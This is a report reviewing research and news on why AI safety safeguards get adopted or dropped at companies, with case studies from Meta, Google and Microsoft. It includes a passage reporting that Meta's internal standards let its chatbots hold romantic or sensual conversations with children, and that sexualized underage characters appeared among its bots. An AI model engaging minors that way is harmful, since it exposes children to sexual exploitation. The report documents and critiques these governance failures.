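Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study and some after their interviews. This may have made them more bitter or more willing to talk, but it also supports what they said about how precarious their teams were.

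### Disability at one company

*Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There* (Moharana, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower subject, accessibility, in more detail. The researchers interviewed 25 people who worked on generative AI at their own employer, a large technology company they do not name. They chose the 25 from 81 volunteers, deliberately including data scientists and safety analysts as well as accessibility specialists.

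The company had had accessibility rules for years. Some were compulsory, and only senior leaders could grant exceptions, which were usually temporary. Yet a team building a voice product overlooked captions, which deaf users need and the rules required. Nobody had decided to drop them, but the team had no accessibility representative to remind everyone. A manager recalled that people panicked when they noticed.

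The newer responsible AI reviews had more general guidelines, which the company was still rewriting during the interviews. A safety analyst said that reviewers raised an accessibility problem when it seemed especially serious, but that they had no clear threshold for what counted. In effect, whether a problem could block a launch depended on who reviewed the product. For some launches, reviewers had not asked whether the product worked with a screen reader, the software that reads a screen aloud to blind users.

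Reviewers also tested for some groups more than others. One analyst listed gender, race and religion as the usual subjects of testing and said disability had never been a focus. A researcher who proposed adding disability to test plans said partner teams usually ignored the suggestion or crossed it off, sometimes citing a lack of resources.

Even when staff identified a problem, they could disagree about who should fix it. A software team and a hardware team passed one accessibility fault back and forth, each saying the other was responsible. Generative AI makes such disputes more likely, because the team that builds a product often gets its model from another team and can't change it.

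Two cases in the study suggest that more safeguards are not always better. One team wanted to improve the company's internal support for employees who used assistive devices by interviewing them. The company's approval process for protecting participants in such studies took so long that the team gave up on the interviews and moved on to other work. Another team was building a tool to describe images to blind users, and company policy required a filter that blocked sexual content. A safety analyst objected to the filter because sighted users could see the same pictures. If the team had removed it, a simple count of safeguards would have recorded one as dropped, even though a safety employee had asked for the change.

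The study also describes a successful effort by a manager on a new AI product, who noticed that its requirements didn't cover accessibility. It wasn't her job, but she added the company's compulsory standards to the document, borrowed testers from another team and kept reminding people for about six months. Eventually the lead program manager found some staff for the work. The first manager thought this was mostly because her colleagues had grown tired of hearing about it. An accessibility expert who might have helped her had already left after a reorganization and layoffs.

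### How staff persuade people without authority

*RAI Advocacy*, by Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, is based on interviews with 22 people who considered themselves advocates of responsible AI (RAI). Sixteen worked at the same company as two of the researchers, who list Microsoft as their employer, and six worked elsewhere. Only eight had RAI in their job descriptions. The others volunteered for it or raised it while doing other work. The researchers grouped the advocates' accounts into 14 strategies and found the advocates outside the main company "eerily similar" to those inside it.

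The reviewer of the morning check-in could use many of these tactics to save the two-message limit. She might begin by finding out which member of the product team the others listen to, as one of Ali's interviewees did. She would avoid the words "ethics" and "responsible AI", which make some engineers defensive, and say she wanted to help the team make a better product. She could remind the team of an embarrassing failure. She won't be in the room when executives decide, so she would give the manager a single page to show them. If the team still refused, she might settle for a limit of four messages and try for two in the next version.

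Company policy helps an advocate who uses it carefully. One advocate compared a policy to a hammer and advised tapping a nail lightly first, so that someone else might finish the job. Another valued a review committee because products had to meet its minimum standard before shipping. Advocates at companies with weaker rules appealed to habits their colleagues already had. One told a team that its decision not to run AI on confidential emails was a responsible AI safeguard, though the team had never called it one.

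These tactics work best on people who are already sympathetic. One advocate found arguing with indifferent colleagues so draining that they now worked mainly with those who cared. Ali's interviewees sometimes gave up on uninterested teams altogether. The staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed often worked with product teams whose members had a personal interest in ethics and time to help. As a result, a risky product with an unsympathetic manager may get less attention than a fairly safe one with a sympathetic manager. Only a compulsory review can correct this, because it doesn't depend on the manager's goodwill.

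Advocates also take personal risks. One advocate presented business arguments and customer concerns to an executive, who kept treating the presentation as an accusation of racism. An interviewee in Ali's study left his company because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have no protection when he reported it. People who give up or leave are less likely to volunteer for a study of advocates, so the tactics that Duran and colleagues collected come from people who kept going. The researchers didn't measure how often any tactic succeeded, and suggest that others should.

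### Four arguments that win support

Deng and colleagues found four arguments, recurring across many studies, that staff use to win support from product teams and executives. These arguments appeal to different interests, so they help different safeguards.

The simplest argument for a safeguard is that it will take little effort. Staff can make this true by building the safeguard into tools that engineers already use. In the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, some teams offered harmful-content detectors that any product team in the company could connect to, and added fairness measurements to the standard testing system. This approach suits filters and automatic tests, but not a month of testing by clinicians, because shortening that testing would weaken the safeguard.

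Staff also argue that safety is good for long-term profit and reputation, because users will trust a safer product and the company will avoid scandals and lawsuits. They often present safety as a matter of quality, and sometimes it is, as with a chatbot that invents facts, which is both less safe and less useful. The argument is weaker when few people would benefit. One engineer wanted to improve local community content that helps people take part in civic life, but the product team resisted because the content was too small a share of the total to affect its main targets. The argument is weaker still when a safeguard makes people use the product less.

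Pointing to customer demand is a more immediate version of the same appeal. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once staff could show that customers were asking for it. A business customer can refuse to sign a contract until it gets what it wants, but a teenager using a free chatbot has much less influence, and a person defrauded with the help of someone else's chatbot isn't a customer.

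Preparing for legal requirements seems to change product teams' behavior more effectively than anything else, according to interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer says a regulation requires something, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." A law adds the risk of a fine or lawsuit to a speculative harm, and executives already know how to weigh that risk. Even a law that hasn't taken effect can help staff get money and people. Interviewees may overestimate the effect of regulation, since they see a lawyer settle the argument in a meeting but don't always see what the company does later.

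The influence of law probably also explains why privacy comes first when researchers ask practitioners to rank their concerns. Privacy led in all four surveys in the review that made such comparisons, published between 2022 and 2025. Fairness and transparency ranked near the top in two of them and lower in the other two. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy law already applied to ordinary software, so companies had hired privacy lawyers and set up privacy reviews before most of them had anyone working on AI fairness. The surveys can't separate the effect of the law from that of the lawyers and reviews, and a high ranking doesn't prove that privacy safeguards survive more often.

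Critics object that a company persuaded to act by profit will do only what looks good. The reviewers cite Metcalf and colleagues (2019) and a 2024 study by Mittal and colleagues, which describe companies adopting fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. Practitioners in many other studies shared this worry. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that when a fix would hurt the product and there is no immediate legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road."

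The objection is right about the argument's limits, but that doesn't mean staff should stop using it. A working filter protects users equally well whatever the executive's reason for approving it, and the realistic alternative may be no filter. The reason matters when circumstances change. If a team adopted a safeguard because it expected higher profits, and an A/B test then shows that it reduces use, the team's own argument becomes a reason to remove it.

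Legal arguments can produce superficial safeguards as well. One of Ahlawat's interviewees had worked on explaining AI decisions to users until their team moved to legal compliance, and felt that the team now served the company rather than its users. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator but don't change its products. They cite the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on US employment discrimination law. Employers responded to vague legal duties by creating formal procedures, which courts came to accept as evidence of good conduct even where little had changed for workers.

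A crisis also gives safety staff an opening to make changes, though they can't plan one. Ahlawat and colleagues found that some changes made in an emergency remained after it ended. One engineer built a way to tell different kinds of sensitive content apart during high-risk periods, such as elections and public unrest. That work later led to a broader project on sensitive content.

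## What product managers report about the safeguards they adopt

Safety staff say product managers control the schedule and can leave safeguards out of it. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) asked product managers for their own account in *Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers*, later retitled *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. Google supported the study, which combines 25 interviews with a survey of 303 people.

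All 25 interviewees worked in the United States, 80% of them in technology. A large Californian technology company invited its employees and partners to take part, and some interviewees then referred others. The researchers asked what responsible use of generative AI meant to them, what their teams did about it, what got in the way, and what had happened when they raised a concern.

The survey's respondents were a different group, recruited for $4 each through Prolific, a website that pays people to fill in questionnaires. About half were product managers and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Only a fifth worked in information technology, not many more than in manufacturing. The results therefore apply more to ordinary companies that use AI than to OpenAI or Google.

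The main question was also broad, because it was about actions people took "when using gen AI tools", which covers both building a product and doing office work. Someone who removes customers' names from a spreadsheet before pasting it into ChatGPT could tick the box for protecting privacy, even if her product has no privacy safeguards.

### Small actions come first

The questionnaire listed nine practices, and about 80% of respondents had adopted at least one. Training was among the more common practices, at 42.6%, and 38.3% had asked about a model's data or limits. Only 14.2% had done adversarial testing or red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. The *Gen AI Survey Report*, an unsigned analysis notebook that matches the survey's data, implies that about 40% worked with colleagues responsible for AI fairness or safety and 30% tested for bias.

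When the researchers asked interviewees for specific examples of these actions, virtually everyone described something small, such as checking that the companies and web addresses in a chatbot's answer existed, or keeping private data out of it. These "micro-moments", as the researchers call them, hardly slowed development and didn't need a superior's approval. The researchers noticed that interviewees did not describe bolder steps such as delaying a launch.

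The table sorts the nine practices roughly from cheap to expensive and adds a delayed launch for comparison. The survey didn't measure cost or effect, so the entries are estimates for an ordinary product team.

| Practice | Time | Approval needed | Likely effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take training | Hours | None | Small, unless it changes a later decision |
| Ask about a model's data or limits | Hours to days | None | Small, unless the team then picks another model |
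| Protect private data | Minutes in office work, weeks in a product | None in office work, several teams in a product | Large for privacy, little for other harms |
| Document data and model decisions | Days | Usually none | Indirect, by helping others find problems |
| Work with responsible AI colleagues | Days to weeks | None to ask, the product team's to change anything | Depends on what the product team accepts |
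| Use methods that explain a model's output | Days to weeks | Engineers' time | Indirect |
| Test for bias | Days to weeks | Engineers' time, sometimes a budget | Moderate if the team fixes what it finds |
| Audit the AI tools | Weeks | A budget and access | Moderate to large if the team fixes what it finds |
| Red-team the product | Weeks | A budget and access | Large if the team fixes what it finds |
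| Delay the launch | Weeks to months | Executives | Large if the team uses the time well |

Most of the easy practices only give the team information. Within a week, the product manager of the morning check-in could finish a course, ask the model's developer how the model handles talk of self-harm, and write up the answer, but the chatbot would still send forty cheerful messages to a user in hospital. The two-message limit would prevent this, and an engineer might be able to write it in an afternoon, but it is hard to get approved once it has lost the A/B test.

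Even expensive tests may not lead to a change. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), 19 people who build products on language models described how they test those products. Some collected plenty of results but couldn't tell whether a failure came from their instructions to the model, the documents the software had looked up, or the model itself. These teams wanted to fix the failures but didn't know where to start, which is a different problem from the one safety staff complain about, that product teams won't make fixes.

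A few safeguards that take little effort may protect people well. Keeping customers' records out of an outside chatbot takes minutes and removes one way for the records to leak. Choosing a less risky product could protect people more. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) introduces an exercise in which a team compares 10 to 20 product ideas in under two hours, weighing ethical risks alongside cost, feasibility and demand. Professionals who tried it were receptive and identified low-risk, high-benefit ideas. But they said they didn't often brainstorm new products, so it isn't clear who in a company would use it.

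### Uncertainty, other teams and incentives

Smith and colleagues give three main reasons why product managers don't do more, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

The first challenge is uncertainty. In the survey, 77% said they lacked clarity about what responsible use looks like, but 27% reported no challenges at all. These figures add up to more than 100%, so either at least a dozen people ticked both boxes or one figure is wrong. The interviews are more convincing evidence of uncertainty. One product manager, asked about his company's AI principles, replied "Let's Google" and read out what he found. Another said colleagues didn't know what to test, or why.

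Product managers also assumed that other teams were taking care of safety. One interviewee, whom the study calls Peter, said a product needed so many approvals before launch that he trusted his colleagues to have checked it, and admitted that this might be "a cop-out". The survey adds little evidence of this assumption. Respondents who said that expectations of them were unclear reported more discomfort about raising problems (3.23 on a five-point scale, against 2.85 for the others), but discomfort doesn't show that anyone left the work to another team. The published statistics also imply that only about 50 respondents said expectations were unclear.

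Still, Peter assumed that a product reaching him had already passed review, whereas safety staff can usually only advise. If both are true of the same company, the product manager is waiting for an objection that the reviewer cannot enforce, and a product could launch without anybody having decided that its risks were acceptable.

The evidence on incentives is the strongest of the three. Only 19% of respondents said their organization had clear incentives for using generative AI responsibly. An interviewee called Jae explained that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", so an employee whose launch is blocked loses a promotion too. Respondents who complained of missing incentives rated business pressure, such as speed to market, a bigger obstacle than other respondents did (4.03 out of 5, against 3.43). This doesn't prove that better incentives would relieve the pressure,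 since people in a hurried company may simply notice more of its faults.

*The playbook for responsible generative AI development and use* (Smith, 2025) advises leaders to change these incentives. It also advises product managers to record their "micro-moments", or small actions, and present them in performance reviews. Keeping such a record is easy, but it could encourage more small actions of the same kind, because a manager can list ten privacy checks as achievements far more easily than one postponed launch.

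Leadership seems to matter, though less than the study's headline numbers suggest. The study reports that people whose leaders had expressed commitment to responsible AI were 2.38 times more likely to test for bias, but the *Gen AI Survey Report* shows that this is a ratio of odds. Among people with committed leaders, 41% tested for bias, a little less than twice the 22% among those without. For working with responsible AI colleagues, the study gives a ratio of 3.72, but the notebook gives 2.89, which corresponds to 54% with such colleagues and 29% without.

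Differences between companies probably explain some of that gap. Respondents could work with a responsible AI team only if their company had one, and companies that fund such a team are also more likely to have leaders who talk about responsible AI. Even where leaders had expressed commitment, most respondents did not test for bias.

### Developers who build on other companies' models

Many product teams build on a model that another company trained. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 16 of these developers, surveyed 86 more, and classified the failures in 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms.

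These developers gave the highest priority to ensuring the quality of data, even though it can take a lot of work. It scored 3.25 on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority), while documentation scored 2.93 and collecting users' feedback about failures came last at 2.86. Better data makes a product work better, and engineers can usually improve it without asking anyone outside the team. Documentation mostly helps other people, and users' feedback tends to arrive after the launch. Product managers and developers may therefore both be choosing practices that are within their own authority and fit their existing goals, and low effort may be only part of the explanation.

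Surprisingly few interviewees described low-effort checks at the start of a project. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 tested their product for failures, but only five described studying a model's background and risks, and only three described working out which topics or groups needed special care. Half of the interviewees relied on their model and service suppliers to have taken precautions. One developer said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." Peter similarly trusted other teams in his own company, but this developer was trusting a company that may know nothing about the product.

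The evidence on early checks is limited. An interviewee who didn't mention a check may still have done it, and the survey can't resolve this because it covered only practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned.

Survey respondents may also underestimate the risk of misuse. About 31% of the recorded incidents involved people using software irresponsibly or for something it wasn't meant to do, as when a company let an automated system dismiss employees without human oversight. Respondents rated this the least important of eight concerns, although their average score was still 4.21 out of 5. The comparison is loose because the incident database includes self-driving cars and other systems unlike the respondents' own. Computer vision featured in 43% of incidents but only 15% of the respondents' projects.

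### Time and pressure to launch

In the same survey, 74% of developers agreed that lack of money made failures harder to prevent, and more than 80% said the same about lack of staff. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 AI product companies linked to a startup accelerator, from December 2025 and January 2026. Only five had dedicated testers. At 19, developers tested the product as a side task, so the people whose tests could delay a feature were often responsible for finishing it.

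The software testing company Tricentis asked organizations more directly about pressure from leaders. ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI generated code* reports that 60% of organizations surveyed shipped untested code in 2026, slightly fewer than the year before. But 32% now admitted doing so knowingly, mainly because leaders put speed before quality. The survey covered software in general, and Tricentis profits when companies worry about testing. Still, organizations rarely admit to knowingly skipping tests, and they had little reason to invent it.

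### Why training is a weak measure

These surveys rely on self-reports, and people given a list of praiseworthy actions are tempted to tick more than they have taken, although anonymity reduces the temptation. Smith and colleagues also sent interviewees the questions in advance, and Peter said this had encouraged him to look into the subject first. His answers may therefore make him seem slightly better prepared than he was in his usual work.

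People can also underreport safeguards if they don't know what others in the company do. Digitalisation World's *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications* covers a 2025 survey of more than 4,400 people by Applause, another testing company. It reports that a third of organizations used rigorous methods such as red teaming, more than twice the share in the product managers' survey. The two surveys reached different people, but a product manager may also have left the box unchecked because a security team did the testing.

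Another problem with training is that even an honest answer reveals little. Someone who has attended one course and done nothing else counts among the 80% who adopted a practice. Smith and colleagues class training with the practices that need more resources, and a good course does cost a company money to design. But attending one takes a product manager a few hours and doesn't change the launch date, so a company could train every employee within a month without changing the products it releases.

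Some training is surely useful, since a team that doesn't understand bias can't remove it. To find out how useful it is, researchers would have to compare the products of trained and untrained teams, or count how often each team changed a plan because of a risk. The questionnaire covered what training people had received and when, but not whether they had changed or delayed anything as a result.

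## Internal documents from Meta, Google and Microsoft

Leaked memos and court exhibits avoid some of the problems of surveys because they were written around the time of the decisions. Most of those now public come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and concern disputes over its news feed, advertising and chatbots. Reports from 2023 describe similar disputes at Google and Microsoft.

### Facebook's news feed in 2020

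In January 2018, Facebook changed the algorithm that chooses and orders the posts in each user's News Feed. It began to favor posts likely to produce "meaningful social interactions," which it counted in points: one for a like, five for an emoji reaction, and 30 for a substantial comment. Publishers and political parties soon learned which posts earned points. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports that one Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from half of its output to 80%.

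Facebook's data scientists wanted to reduce the part of the formula that boosted posts likely to keep drawing shares and comments as they spread further from the original poster. Early tests on civic and health posts had reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Facebook make the change more widely. The objection was that this might lower "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). In an April 2020 memo, Stepanov told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

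Facebook therefore shipped a weaker version of the safeguard, for civic and health posts and in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. In August 2021, it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. In a memo about the coverage it expected, Facebook argued that polarization in the United States had been growing for decades before social media. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the company held back a fix that had already worked on false health posts.

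Stepanov's memo is her account of what Zuckerberg said in a meeting. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how large a "material" loss would be or the results of any wider test. If the change would have lowered all interactions by a tenth and barely reduced false posts, refusing it was defensible. Zuckerberg had also accepted a fall in one measure of use. He predicted publicly that the 2018 redesign would reduce the time people spent on Facebook, and it did. Facebook kept the redesign, which slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people who visited each day.

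### The 0.15% limit on fighting scam ads

Managers can argue about what counts as a material loss. In Meta's advertising business, they had a number. Jeff Horwitz, by then at Reuters, reported it in November 2025 in a story that the prize's website reprints under The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and the company bans those it considers at least 95% certain to be doing so. Stricter enforcement would stop more scams but would cost revenue, partly because the software also blocks honest advertisers by mistake. According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions costing Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. Meta's revenue for those six months was about $90 billion:

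0.0015 × $90 billion = $135 million

Another document put Meta's revenue from scam ads with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months. The $135 million limit on lost revenue is a little under 4% of that, but the share of those ads the team could remove may have been higher or lower. Meta sells advertising space by auction, so when it removes one ad, another bidder can take the space and Meta loses only the difference in price. But losses from wrongly blocked ads also counted towards the limit. Without knowing the size of both effects, nobody outside Meta can work out how much fraud the team could have stopped within the limit.

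The story doesn't identify who set the figure. The manager overseeing the work passed it on with the advice "Let's be cautious." Executives had shown Zuckerberg a plan for "moderate" enforcement in October 2024. They then set targets for gradually shrinking the share of Meta's revenue that came from ads for scams, unlawful gambling and banned products. Meta estimated this share at 10.1% for 2024, and the executives wanted it down to 7.3% by the close of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

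Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The manager apparently told staff to stay within the projection, which could make it a limit in practice, but no published document describes the team reaching $135 million and stopping. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out that no platform publishes how common scams are, so it is also hard to tell whether Meta tolerated more fraud than its rivals.

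Better evidence that enforcement gave way to revenue comes from Meta's business with Chinese advertisers, which Horwitz and Tham described in December 2025. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9%. The team then had to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to one document. Meta disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary, that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered its disbanding, and that he had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The reporters couldn't find out what Zuckerberg had said. The fall and later rise in the share suggest that the team was effective.

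In May 2025, Meta staff found 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts with special protection from automatic removal. When asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind the accounts, an employee said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the ads, and even then wanted to check that colleagues working on advertising growth wouldn't object. Stone said these figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

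### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta's own reviewers approved the weak rule for its chatbots. "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the bots, which were open to users from the age of 13. Horwitz reported in August 2025 that the standards allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

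Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Horwitz doesn't report that any of them proposed a stricter rule, or explain why they accepted this one. Current and former employees told him the standards reflected an emphasis on engagement. Two of them said Zuckerberg had scolded product managers in 2024 for introducing digital companions too cautiously, and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

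Stone confirmed that the document was authentic. He said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also said the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta declined to release the revised document.

If the passages were a mistake, several departments approved the mistake, which is quite possible in such a long document. The standards don't show who wrote those passages or how often a bot followed them with a real child. But they are a reason not to count sign-offs as safeguards. A company that required approval from lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist would score well in a survey of responsible practices, even if those reviewers approved passages like these.

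### Emails in New Mexico v. Meta

Documents from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta do record objections. The state's attorney general sued in 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the employee messages that became public in January 2026. Safety staff wanted two safeguards and seem to have won the argument over one.

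In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors. He didn't think this was "advisable or defensible", and Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. According to a February message, Zuckerberg also opposed it and wanted to keep sexually explicit conversations away from at least younger teenagers.

Staff also wanted parents to be able to turn the chatbots off. In March, one employee wrote that they had "pushed hard" for this, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision." Reuters does not report a specific reason for the refusal. According to a summary of a February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to stress "choice and non-censorship" and to be "less restrictive than proposed", though the only example given concerned conversations with adults. Nick Clegg,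 then head of global policy, warned that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

Meta released the companions in early 2024. By April 2025, The Wall Street Journal had found sexualized underage characters among Meta's chatbots, although Zuckerberg had reportedly opposed letting adults use such characters for romance. A product can lack a safeguard even after an executive accepts the recommendation for it. Meta removed teenagers' access to the companions in January 2026, pending a new version.

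Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and argued that even so, they showed Zuckerberg ordering limits. He is right about the limits, but that doesn't answer the claim about parental controls. The evidence for that claim is indirect. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filing, and the most damaging one is an employee's report of what another group's leaders said he had decided. Those leaders could have invoked him to end an argument over a proposal they disliked.

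The trial did not settle this point. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge held that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered the company to keep minors in New Mexico out of romantic or sexualized conversations with its chatbots. The judge cited an expert on child exploitation, not the staff messages, for the finding that people used the chatbots this way. The judge also remarked that Meta had "expressed exasperated surprise" that teenagers did not use the chatbots as instructed, after the company had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its other safety tools.

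### Automated reviews at Meta

The safety staff in these emails had a chance to object, but in 2025 Meta began to remove people from most of its pre-launch product reviews. The objection to this safeguard was that human review was slow. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, told employees in March that the company was "empowering product teams".

Under the new process, according to Allyn and Bond, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met these requirements. Some projects with new risks still go to human reviewers, but otherwise the product team decides whether to request a human review. Meta introduced the system during April and May. Shibu (2025) reports in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* that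 Meta cut jobs in its risk organization in October 2025, and that Protti explained that technology could now handle routine work. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number of jobs cut at more than 100.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, which is reasonable if the questionnaire correctly identifies low-risk decisions. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automation could reduce duplicated work as long as people checked it. But Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

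The documents don't show whether the software makes better or worse decisions than human reviewers, because they don't compare the two. They also don't identify a launch that a person would have stopped. Meta can't abolish privacy reviews, since its agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires them. Decisions about products in the European Union were to stay with the company's headquarters in Ireland.

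### Google's launch of Bard

Google staff objected to an entire product, Bard, the company's answer to ChatGPT. Google asked employees to test it shortly before its public launch in March 2023. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that one tester said Bard gave scuba-diving advice "which would likely result in serious injury or death". The article reprints a Bloomberg investigation that drew on 18 current and former workers. In February, an employee had posted an internal message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it. Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* reports that almost 7,000 people saw the message.

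The safeguard was delaying Bard, and the objection to it was competition from OpenAI. According to Digital Trends, a risk evaluation in March by Jen Gennai's team at Google concluded that Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready, but Gennai, who led AI governance, overruled it. The safety staff were therefore overruled by their own boss, not by a product manager.

Google released Bard to the public as an experiment, with a notice that it might display inaccurate information. Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch. According to 9to5Google, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles.

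Bloomberg did not publish the evaluation, so readers can't tell whether "not ready" meant another week of work or another year. The employees' complaints also mix poor product quality, such as a chatbot being useless, with danger to users, such as fatal advice to a diver. The 7,000 people who saw the message may have cared mostly about Google's reputation.

The same reporting suggests which safeguards were hardest to drop. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary except in sensitive areas such as biometrics, according to Futurism. Google also scored products on their readiness for release. According to The Internet Patrol, child safety still had to score 100%, but Gennai suggested in December 2022 that compromises might be necessary in other areas.

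Google has changed its review process since then. Wired reported in January 2024 that the company had split up Gennai's team after she left the post. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a stricter approval for models with dangerous capabilities than anything reported about Bard's launch. But that requirement wouldn't have stopped Bard, because bad advice about scuba diving is far below the levels that trigger it.

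### Microsoft's image generator

Microsoft's case also dates from the rush that followed ChatGPT's release. In March 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, who helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. At the time of the reorganization, a vice president told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

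The team had written a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In tests, an artist's name and a medium such as painting were enough to produce images that people could hardly tell from the artist's own work. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for an artist's work that would appear when somebody searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft released the tool in several test countries without adopting either proposal.

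Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true, if Microsoft made other changes. The article doesn't report who rejected the two proposals or why. The layoffs don't prove that Microsoft was punishing the team, since they were part of a company-wide cut of 10,000 jobs. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, and said that its total investment in this work was growing, but it laid off the people who worked with designers on particular products.

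Today, Microsoft's process starts with a form, like Meta's, but certain answers trigger a Sensitive Use review. At Meta, the product team often chooses whether a person reviews its work. Microsoft's rule is better in theory, because a hurried team can't opt out of review without giving false answers. The rule may not catch the Image Creator problem, though, because an illustrator's lost income doesn't clearly fit any of the categories that trigger a review.

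### Four ways to turn down a safeguard

These companies turned down safeguards in a few recurring ways, which are not equally hard on every kind of safeguard.

Some managers set a fixed ceiling on cost. One advantage is that below the ceiling, safety staff may not have to ask permission, and they can choose whatever stops the most fraud for each dollar lost. But the ceiling doesn't depend on the harm to users, so it would be $135 million whether scam ads cost them $200 million or $20 billion. It also rules out large measures before anyone discusses their benefits. Meta considered verifying the identity of all its advertisers, which its staff thought would reduce fraud. They estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8% of revenue, 32 times the 0.15% limit. In late 2024, staff planned to announce universal verification, but the leadership changed its mind, and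 the documents Horwitz read don't explain why. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures.

Other decisions require that a metric not fall. In practice, almost no drop is allowed, which most affects safeguards that work by reducing use. An internal Meta presentation from May 2020, which the First Judicial District Court cites, included a diagram with arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". Anyone proposing fewer notifications would have to answer the objection that people would spend less time on the product.

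Meta had measured some of the harm from its products, although safety staff often say they lose because harm is hard to measure. A presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behavior associated with problematic use. A company can measure both harm and engagement and still make only one of them a condition for launch. Zuckerberg's condition for the ranking change was about MSI, and Hagey and Horwitz don't report a similar condition that false posts must not increase.

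An executive can also override the staff, as Gennai reportedly did at Google. The executive can be held accountable for the result only if the company keeps a proper record of the decision. The phrase "Mark decision" is a poor record because it gives no reason and Zuckerberg could still deny that he made the decision.

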